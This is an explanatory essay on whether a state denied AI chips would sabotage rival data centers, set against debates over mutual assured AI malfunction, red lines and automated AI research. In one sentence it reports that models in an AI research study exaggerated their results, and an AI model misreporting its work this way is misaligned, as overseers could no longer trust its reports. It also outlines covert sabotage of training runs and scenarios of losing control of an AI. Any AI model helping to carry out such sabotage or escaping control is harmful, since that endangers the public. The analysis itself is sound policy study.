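# Whether a state denied AI chips would sabotage rival data centers

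## Chip denial, enforced pauses and the basic ideas of deterrence

The most capable AI systems need specialized chips that only a few companies, in a few countries, can design and make. The states that host those companies can hold back another state's AI by blocking chip sales to it, a policy known as chip denial. The United States has used this policy against China since 2022 to stay ahead. Some researchers would instead use chip denial to enforce a halt on the most dangerous AI work until developers know how to do that work safely.

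If a coalition of chip-controlling states imposed such a halt on a rival that had never agreed to it, the rival could not buy the chips it needed to compete and would take years to build its own chip industry. But it could still hack the coalition's data centers, place agents among their staff and suppliers, or hit them with missiles or drones (a kinetic attack). Strategists disagree about whether it would do so, and about whether the threat of sabotage would stabilize the halt or wreck it.

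### What a training facility is

Developers make a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in a training run. For weeks or months, chips process a vast amount of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. One chip would need many centuries, so developers divide the work among tens of thousands or more. They put the chips in one building or campus mainly because the chips must constantly exchange partial results and sit idle when the connection is slow. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so the site also needs enough cooling to match its power supply. Companies can link several sites for a single run, but they strongly prefer to use one because linking sites loses some efficiency.

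Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, defines an AI data center as a group of nearby buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, that contain AI chips and have a common owner or operator. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power (the power its computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee followed with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. About four in five of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but their approximate scale is firm. The largest sites are still getting bigger, and Microsoft's Fairwater site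 in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten. Capacity is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site rose from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. Colossus 2 now probably exceeds a million.

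Sites like these are hard to protect. *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis prompted by the drone strikes of 2026, points out that they are big and cannot move, that most stand above ground, and that replacing them takes a great deal of money and labor. Their owners cannot hide them either. Epoch AI finds and measures them largely from satellite images and building permits, and a hostile intelligence service can surely do the same. An attacker would have more trouble knowing what was running inside. A large site can serve many customers at once, so a strike meant for one training run might miss it and cut off hospitals and banks.

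### How chip denial works, and who faces it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age, as a scarce physical input that lets whoever controls it set terms for everyone else. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The three want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. Denying chips to a great power is more ambitious but relies on the same bottlenecks. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and some essential chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and Japan.

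The United States denies chips by refusing export licenses. An exporter has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The Bureau normally presumes denial for states under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, so an application fails unless there is a strong case for it. A company with its headquarters in an embargoed state needs a license even for a data center elsewhere, according to the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

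Chinese companies could long get around the export controls by renting, since they could use American chips in Malaysia without importing any. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips now need a license if they are going to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from embargoed states. The threshold corresponds to the computing power of several hundred good AI chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier site has. The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted.

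China is only partly denied AI chips. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips no more powerful than it. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and a laboratory in the United States must test each shipment first. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

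Even this limited trade has since faltered on both sides. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2. An H200 does about as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the chips Beijing was leaving in storage had roughly seven times Horinger's computing power. This suggests that China is not desperate for any chip it can get, though it may be preparing for a full cutoff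 that it expects one day.

Russia and Iran face a fuller exclusion, because the exception for the H200 does not extend to them. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Russia's AI industry suffers because it lacks cutting-edge chips and engineers have left, and a Kremlin-aligned university estimates that it is three to five years behind the United States and China. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, uses Nvidia A100s, a design from 2020, in its supercomputers. This example also shows a limit of chip denial, which stops a state from adding chips but leaves those already in the country working until they wear out or somebody destroys them.

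Chip denial is also incomplete. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that computers with the company's chips were being smuggled into China, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). How much this matters depends on what China can make at home. The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. If that is right, smuggling on a plausible scale would weaken chip denial but not undo it.

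The coalition is still mostly an idea. So far there is only American law with worldwide reach, which allies follow to varying degrees. Bills in the US Senate would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). This suggests that lawmakers do not think the two countries match those limits now.

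### The enforced pause

An enforced pause is a halt or cap on frontier training that the coalition imposes on outsiders, whether or not it accepts the same limit. As of December 2026, it is only a proposal. Current controls restrict who may buy chips, but none requires anyone, in the United States or abroad, to stop training.

The nearest thing to a detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that thinks the current course of AI development will probably lead to human extinction. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. Control over chips is one of its main parts. A worldwide moratorium, which might last for decades, would come later. The paper rates the risk of war as low under this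 plan, but high if the United States races ahead and takes control of AI development everywhere.

An enforced pause falls between the moratorium and the race for control. It has the same purpose as the moratorium, but some of those subject to it never consented. The moratorium's low rating depends on international agreement, so it cannot be assumed to hold for an enforced pause. Much must also depend on whether the coalition stops its own training. If it does, an excluded state loses time but does not fall further behind. Otherwise, the pause will look from outside much like the race for control.

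### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by shaping what they expect to happen if they do. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. For example, a coalition can bury its data centers and keep spare ones so that an attacker has little to gain. Such protective measures are called hardening. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens harm in return, as when a government warns that it will respond to an attack on a data center by shutting down the attacker's ports. The "denial" in "chip denial" is unrelated and means only a refusal to supply chips.

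Nuclear mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the purest case of deterrence by punishment. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had so many nuclear weapons in submarines and hardened silos that no surprise attack could destroy them all, and the surviving weapons could destroy the attacker as a functioning society. The Pentagon under Robert McNamara set the standard for this destruction at roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Deterrence did not require either side to be able to win, or even to protect its cities. A state that could shoot down the retaliation might risk striking first, which is partly why the two governments limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues modeled their 2025 proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), on MAD. Under MAIM, states deter one another's bids for AI dominance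 by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that advanced AI could undermine MAD itself, for instance by revealing where the submarines are, and a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to share that fear.

A threat to wreck an AI project is only partly like mutual assured destruction (MAD), because it works mainly by making the project fail, which is deterrence by denial. MAD relies on punishment, since a state that strikes first would be ruined in retaliation even if its strike went as planned.

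A threat is credible when its target believes the other side would carry it out. France built its own nuclear force partly because Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris. A red line is an act that a state says or implies it will respond to. Barack Obama drew one in 2012 against the use of chemical weapons in Syria, but the United States did not strike after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus a year later.

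An escalation ladder is a list of hostile steps ordered from mild to severe. The American strategist Herman Kahn published one in 1965 with 44 rungs, the last being all-out nuclear war. A short ladder for data centers might start with spying, then move to hidden interference with a training run, an open cyberattack and finally a missile strike. Both sides can use a ladder to see how far a dispute has gone and what would come next, provided they have the same one in mind.

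Preemptive and preventive attacks differ in timing. A state attacks preemptively when it believes a rival is about to strike, as Israel did when it destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later, when no strike is imminent. The United States seriously considered one in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear program before China had a bomb. Sabotaging a data center because of what its models might be able to do in two years would be preventive. International lawyers mostly allow some preemption but very little prevention, so a state that did this would have a weak legal case.

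### Three aims of sabotage

An excluded state might sabotage a data center to delay its rival, to punish it, or to gain leverage in bargaining. Its motive affects what it would attack and whether it would want anyone to know.

Secrecy helps an attacker whose aim is delay. The attacker gains months or years to catch up whether or not the victim learns who was responsible. Hidden interference may even cause a longer delay than an explosion, since the victim keeps using time and computing power on a training run that is already spoiled. But the attack has to damage something the rival cannot quickly replace.

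Punishment has to be public, or at least unmistakable to the government being punished, because damage that nobody connects with chip denial won't deter anyone from it. The target need not be an AI facility, and damage that takes only a week to repair may be enough. A single attack can also both punish a rival and slow its AI development. Ukraine struck Yandex's data centers in October 2026 in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the attack to delay Russian AI as well, because Russia cannot easily replace the American chips inside.

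A state that sabotages data centers for leverage wants a concession, such as chip licenses, inspectors in the coalition's laboratories, or a cap that also binds the coalition. It has to hold back some of its attacks, because once it has destroyed everything it can reach, it has nothing left to threaten. A small attack that proves it could do more may therefore serve it better than a large one. It must also convince the coalition that the attacks will end if the chips arrive. Since chip denial would already be under way, the coalition would have to publicly reverse its policy. Strategists generally think it is harder to make a government reverse a policy through threats than to deter it from starting one.

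## The case that threats of sabotage keep rivals in check

Supporters of MAIM treat sabotage mainly as a means of delay. If a state can reliably wreck a rival's most dangerous AI project before it succeeds, the rival has much less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues made this case in March 2025, and Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. Both works concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

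### Why a rival's superintelligence looks like a threat

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* points out that if a state builds superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether the state keeps or loses control of it.

If the state kept control, it would have superhuman scientists and engineers that nobody else had, and it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the example of a missile defense good enough to stop a retaliatory nuclear strike. A state with such a defense would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not effectively resist. It might promise to use its power peacefully, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such a promise from the United States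 would reassure Russia, for example.

The state could also lose control of its AI, which would then endanger its allies as much as its enemies. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible path to dominance is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research and design their own successors. In the interview, Hendrycks compared OpenAI's 200 or so researchers with 100,000 AI copies, each world-class and working 100 times as fast as a human. People could supervise very little of that work. He added that the three most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think humans might lose control of the process.

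The recursion also explains why a small lead might matter so much. Critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney observed that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and questioned whether either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that whichever country started a recursion first could leave the other far behind.

Most of the case for MAIM depends on that reply, and no evidence yet settles it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. The main reason China might not expect this is that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralize nuclear weapons. Governments can cut their launch systems off from outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable the rest. A state that expected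 its warheads to survive would have less reason to fear a rival's AI.

### Why states would threaten sabotage, and why rivals would hold back

AI projects are also easy to damage. Their data centers are large and exposed, and most laboratories guard their information poorly. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it would rather spend on staying ahead.

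Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments would act on this, since it is the job of spies and military hackers to study a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. Many analysts in Washington know the arguments about superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja assume that analysts in Beijing are just as alert. But Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues in March 2025 that MAIM described where the world might be later, and that China was not yet thinking in these terms.

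If governments come to think this way, a state considering a bid for dominance has to expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. It could spend hundreds of billions of dollars, alarm every other power and gain nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues think this prospect can restrain states without a treaty, provided their governments understand the situation the same way.

The threat may be useful even against a state that races anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. If it also refused to negotiate or allow inspections, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions and a stronger justification for their response.

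### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project a "maiming attack." They arrange a state's options on an escalation ladder that starts with espionage. Spies find out what a rival is building, where, and how far along it is. This does no damage, but it helps the state choose what to attack later.

The next rung is covert sabotage, by hackers or by insiders whom a foreign service has recruited or blackmailed. They tamper with a model's training so that it performs worse than its developers hoped, or they interfere with chip production. Training runs often fall short of expectations without any sabotage, so the developers may never realize they were attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this rung to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

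An overt cyberattack knocks out a data center's cooling or power, which stops work and makes the disruption obvious. A kinetic attack destroys the site or the equipment that supplies it. The most extreme step is wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens or strikes targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" because a state could stop the work by disabling a nearby power plant. Delaney's list of possible methods includes assassinating leading researchers and setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would ruin electronics across a continent, though Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to use the more extreme ones.

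Unlike the lower rungs, the top rung deters by punishment rather than denial, and a state can use it even when it cannot attack the data centers themselves. An excluded state could therefore still threaten a coalition that protected its AI projects perfectly.

### Why the proposal keeps data centers vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues think that responding to a threat of sabotage with better defenses would fail, and that a serious attempt to build them would be dangerous.

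A state could try to bury its data centers beyond the reach of missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be hard. Upgrading its chips would be harder still, and a project that cannot upgrade soon falls behind. Burial would also not protect against hackers or disloyal staff, and a rival would have years to sabotage the site before it opened.

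Information is also difficult to protect, because many researchers at American laboratories have backgrounds or family in rival states, and many could not get a security clearance. A laboratory that dismissed them would lose much of its talent. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the commentary that Hendrycks posted with the paper, recommends aiming for security that stops terrorists and criminals, and giving much less priority to stopping a superpower.

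Barnett and Scher write that deterrence by sabotage requires security at the main projects to be strong enough to keep AI away from non-state groups, yet weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage one another's work. The range between those limits may be narrow. For example, Hendrycks's commentary recommends security against insiders, who are one of the main means of covert sabotage. A laboratory that protects itself from disgruntled employees probably becomes safer from foreign agents too.

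Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centers. A rumor that one state was doing so could convince others that a bid for dominance had begun and that they had to strike before the work was complete. A new missile defense could cause the same fear, and they take their model from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defenses and left the United States and the Soviet Union mostly open to each other's missiles.

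The comparison with missile defense is limited. A large radar or an interceptor base is visible from space, so each side could check that the other was keeping the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Rivals cannot see good computer security from outside, and companies have ordinary reasons to want it. The United States also withdrew from the treaty in 2002, when it decided that it wanted missile defenses.

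*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over a race, argues that if states hardened their AI projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles, and firing them would risk nuclear escalation. It also predicts that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers work beyond today's frontier without big data centers, leaving no obvious target. MAIM therefore looks temporary, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept this. They hope it will last for some years, until states can build a deterrence system that they can verify.

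### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think mutual vulnerability is enough by itself. They want each side to explain in advance how it would escalate, much as nuclear powers learned to do, so that a government hit by a cyberattack knows that the target is an AI project and does not mistake the attack for the start of a war. They also want states to improve their ability to disrupt AI projects through cyberattacks, since a government with good options for limited action has less reason to use missiles.

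They also want data centers built in remote places. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that this follows the Cold War idea of "city avoidance", under which each side aimed its nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities. Power supply matters as much as distance, because an attack on a plant that also serves a city would harm many people who have nothing to do with AI. Companies have not generally built this way. Colossus 2, for example, is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people.

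A related measure is to keep dangerous projects apart from ordinary services. That would spare hospitals and other customers, but only if the attacker knew which data centers held the dangerous projects. Hendrycks and colleagues would use inspections to establish this, and they expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Inspectors might have AI systems examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, so the owner would not have to reveal commercial or military secrets. Hendrycks's commentary adds round-the-clock cameras, physical visits and records of who owns each chip.

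States could go further and install joint off-switches, which would let more than one government halt a dangerous project. A government that could turn off a project would not need to attack it. An excluded state might well prefer this to sabotage, because it would get a say in what the coalition's laboratories do. The coalition might be very reluctant to agree for the same reason.

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default, which suggests that states would settle into it with little effort. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that simple forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but also that if states are rational and take no cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable". So by default states are able and willing to sabotage each other, but stability has to come from the measures they add. Most of these require cooperation between governments that are threatening each other. The United States and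 the Soviet Union eventually managed this, but only after some very dangerous years.

### Preemption without retaliation or attribution

Nuclear deterrence requires a state to survive a first strike, know who launched it and be able to hit back. Critics have asked whether MAIM could meet the same requirements, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it does not have to. Under MAIM, a state disables a project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, whether or not the rival has attacked anyone. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an essay critical of MAIM, agrees that retaliation is not MAIM's core mechanism.

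For the same reason, the threat of sabotage doesn't depend on attribution. A state can only retaliate if it knows who attacked, but a government that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start, even if it could never prove who did it. This makes MAIM attractive to a weaker state. An excluded state with good hackers could delay a much stronger coalition without winning an open fight or admitting to the sabotage.

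Anonymous sabotage is less useful as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to escalate gradually, so that each step shows the rival where the limits are. If the rival blames the damage on a software bug, it learns nothing about those limits.

Most of what MAIM involves is also hard to call "preemption", since a half-built data center poses no imminent threat of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja justify the word by treating a bid for superintelligence as an imminent threat in itself. They argue that other states could consider it an act of war, which would make the threat of sabotage a form of self-defense. This is fairly convincing for a recursion already under way, but much less so for a site that might one day host one.

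Earlier statements of the proposal were less careful. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed that introduced the paper in March 2025, urged the United States to make clear that a rival's superintelligence project "will provoke retaliation". Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggested that states may preventively sabotage competing projects, while the paper's April version has them threaten to do so. These differences matter because deterrence has already failed once a state carries out the sabotage, and a state that means to retaliate needs attribution, which Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can do without.

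### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney distinguishes descriptive MAIM, a claim about what states will do, from normative MAIM, a claim about what they should do. The descriptive claim is that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because China will threaten or sabotage its projects. The normative claim is that the safest likely path is for the two countries to advance slowly together while each remains able to sabotage the other.

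Delaney puts the odds of the descriptive version at about 25%, the product of three estimates. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power. If it does, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war.

That figure is a personal judgment, and it probably leaves out the outcome that MAIM's supporters want most, which is that the threat alone persuades the United States to hold back. Delaney's second step requires attacks that cause a delay, so this outcome would count as a failure in the calculation. If Delaney's other numbers are right, the chance that MAIM slows AI development, through either attacks or threats, should therefore be somewhat higher than 25%.

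People who expect sabotage can still disagree about MAIM. Someone who wants the United States to win the race would harden data centers, spread training over many sites and promise severe retaliation. Someone who prefers MAIM would build in remote places and deliberately stop short of the strongest cybersecurity. Delaney lists measures for both approaches, and their security measures are nearly opposite. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how one feels about sharing the future with China.

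*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* drew a complaint from a reader on LessWrong, the forum where Hendrycks posted it. The reader admired the work but thought it presented outcomes its authors wanted as inevitable, in the hope of making them happen. The complaint has some merit. A government that keeps hearing that rivals will certainly sabotage its data centers may hold back, as the authors hope, but it may also fortify the data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that they are not calling for attacks.

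*Against racing to AGI*, which comes from outside the group, also supports the normative case. It argues that deterrence slows both sides down, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other. This is an advantage if the main danger is that someone builds superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. But deterrence slows both sides only if each has a project that the other could sabotage.

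### What MAIM implies for an enforced pause

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI. Supporters hope that the major powers will stop once tests show that a model has hazardous abilities such as hacking, but armed forces want exactly those abilities. Without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states would break such a treaty unless it was backed by force.

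This objection only partly applies to an enforced pause, because chip denial limits what the excluded state can build whether or not it agrees. Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a route to halts that states can enforce. They argue that before agreeing to any halt, wary rivals would want a strong means of detecting and stopping violations. Chip denial can help stop violations, but it does little to detect a secret project and gives the excluded state no way to check on the coalition.

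Hendrycks and colleagues just as firmly oppose a monopoly, in which one state races to superintelligence and dictates terms to the rest. Their main example is an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, which a congressional advisory commission recommended in 2024. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that nobody could keep such a project secret. Satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert, people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared, and rivals would then sabotage the project.

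By the same logic, an excluded state would threaten to sabotage a coalition that denied it chips and kept training its own frontier models, even if the coalition sincerely meant only to keep AI safe. If the coalition also halted its own training and let the excluded state verify this, the excluded state would have no bid for dominance to stop. It might still resent the loss of chips and want to punish the coalition, but MAIM would give it no reason to attack.

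Hendrycks and colleagues aimed their chip policy at terrorists and other rogue actors, not at powerful states. Rogue actors are hard to deter, so it is safer to keep chips from them. The policy also suits all the great powers, since none of them wants terrorists to have advanced AI, but a great power has no comparable interest in helping to enforce controls against itself. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* treats denying chips to powerful states as a separate question, which it calls "worth considering" but outside the paper's focus.

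Supporters of MAIM do, however, value the American lead in chips. Time's op-ed calls the West's advantage decisive and asks for stronger export controls, though its stated aim is to keep computing power from dangerous people. But a wide lead in chips makes a monopoly easier to imagine. MAIM is supposed to reassure each state that no rival will suddenly leave it behind, and denying chips to a great power makes it less confident of that.

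It also makes the threat of sabotage one-sided. If an excluded state has no frontier project of its own, the coalition has nothing similar to sabotage in return. MAIM could still restrain the coalition, because it does not depend on retaliation. But it could not restrain the excluded state in the same way, so the coalition would have to deter attacks by defending its data centers or threatening something else.

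Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to discussing an excluded state when they suggest that states with weak domestic AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models. They give this as an example of what could happen without the measures they propose, and they offer no evidence about Russian thinking. The *Time* op-ed gives Vladimir Putin little chance of getting superintelligence first, and Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage rivals, since it cannot otherwise compete.

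Chip denial may push a state into this group, because it weakens the state's own AI program. It also makes theft less rewarding, since a state that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models as the United States, and Russia, with far fewer chips, would be worse off.

Chip denial does much less to the state's ability to disrupt its rivals. Missiles, drones and human agents do not depend on frontier AI chips. Hacking may come to depend on them more as AI improves, so an excluded state could slowly fall behind in hacking. By Hendrycks and Khoja's own reasoning, a state denied chips could still use sabotage, and should try that before war. It would reach the point they fear if the coalition also made its data centers and models too secure to attack or steal.

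Russia is closer to that point than China, partly because it has been denied chips and partly because its AI industry has lost engineers. China has domestic chips, and its best models are probably only months behind the American ones. It can still hope to catch up, which gives it less reason to gamble on a war.

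## The case that such threats would not deter

Many critics accept that a state could damage a rival's data centers but doubt that this prospect would make the rival hold back. David Abecassis made that case in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Drawing on the academic literature on deterrence, Abecassis lists seven conditions for a threat to work:

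1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The threatening state can tell when the rival crosses it.
3. The threatening state can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes that the state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the state is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival hopes to gain.
7. The rival weighs costs and benefits when it decides.

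Abecassis thinks MAIM's main flaw is that it lacks a clear red line that states can monitor. Without one, the first three conditions cannot be met. The fourth and sixth are doubtful because sabotage would probably only delay a project. Abecassis is less sure that the other two fail. A state might prove its will by escalating one step at a time, and cautious leaders might give up a project that would probably fail, however large the reward.

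### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, counting only fully autonomous research and not today's AI-assisted research. Abecassis objects that this line comes very late, because a laboratory might need little time to get from an acceptable use, such as AI that develops software on its own, to a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. The threatening state would have to notice and respond within that time.

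Each new AI model also speeds up research only a little more than the last, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Strategists call this gradual approach salami slicing. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved toward superintelligence bit by bit.

A state could draw the line earlier, for example at training a model with a certain level of skill in cyberattacks, a possibility Barnett and Scher mention. But developers usually improve many abilities at once, so a model meant for ordinary programming probably also gets better at AI research. Abecassis adds that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that they can make a model much more capable after its main training, for instance by giving it better tools. A foreign government would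 have to judge all this from outside. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier still, at making chips or building large data centers.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would have time to stop an intelligence recursion, since under most projections it would take months to years to reach superintelligence. If that were too little time, inspections could still help states commit to earlier red lines.

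Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no state has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require people to act reasonably also work without a precise threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as poorly defined as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would deter nobody, but they expect governments to clarify vague lines through regular talks. If the talks fail, a state can use mild sabotage at first to show a rival that it has gone too far.

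The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice if half the United States lost electricity, so American leaders could decide afterward whether the damage was too much. A recursion could begin without any visible change to the data center. A vague line can deter if both sides can see roughly how close a rival is to it, so the dispute depends largely on what states can observe. Sabotage is also a poor way to send a message, because a laboratory does many things at once and its government would have to guess which one provoked the attack.

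### How much of AI research is already automated

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work at leading American laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company's research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own. The company also announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

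Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into its products and systems by May 2026. Claude was much weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and the best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

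In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. They gave two leading models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published. The better model achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and both models exaggerated their results. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, though progress has been exceptionally fast.

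By the strict definition, nobody had publicly begun recursive self-improvement, but people close to the work use the term loosely. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who calls recursive self-improvement in the broadest sense "a present phenomenon". A foreign intelligence officer who heard that remark might well conclude that a recursion had begun.

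If a state's red line is fully autonomous AI research, a rival laboratory could also pull far enough ahead to win the race without crossing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had already criticized the company for overlooking the possibility that AI research would speed up greatly before AI could do all of it.

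The line may soon matter in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursion less than a year away. That is much sooner than Owen and Bye's results suggest, and the gap shows how little experts agree on the timing.

### What a rival could observe

Jason Ross Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers argues that a government might miss a dangerous project until too late or attack a harmless one. For example, American officials could see China stockpiling chips and infer a push for superintelligence when China was preparing a national cloud service. Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes.

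The things governments can most easily track are chips, computing power and data centers, but these are unreliable guides to AI progress. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less than American companies spent on theirs, and senior officials from two American administrations said R1 surprised them.

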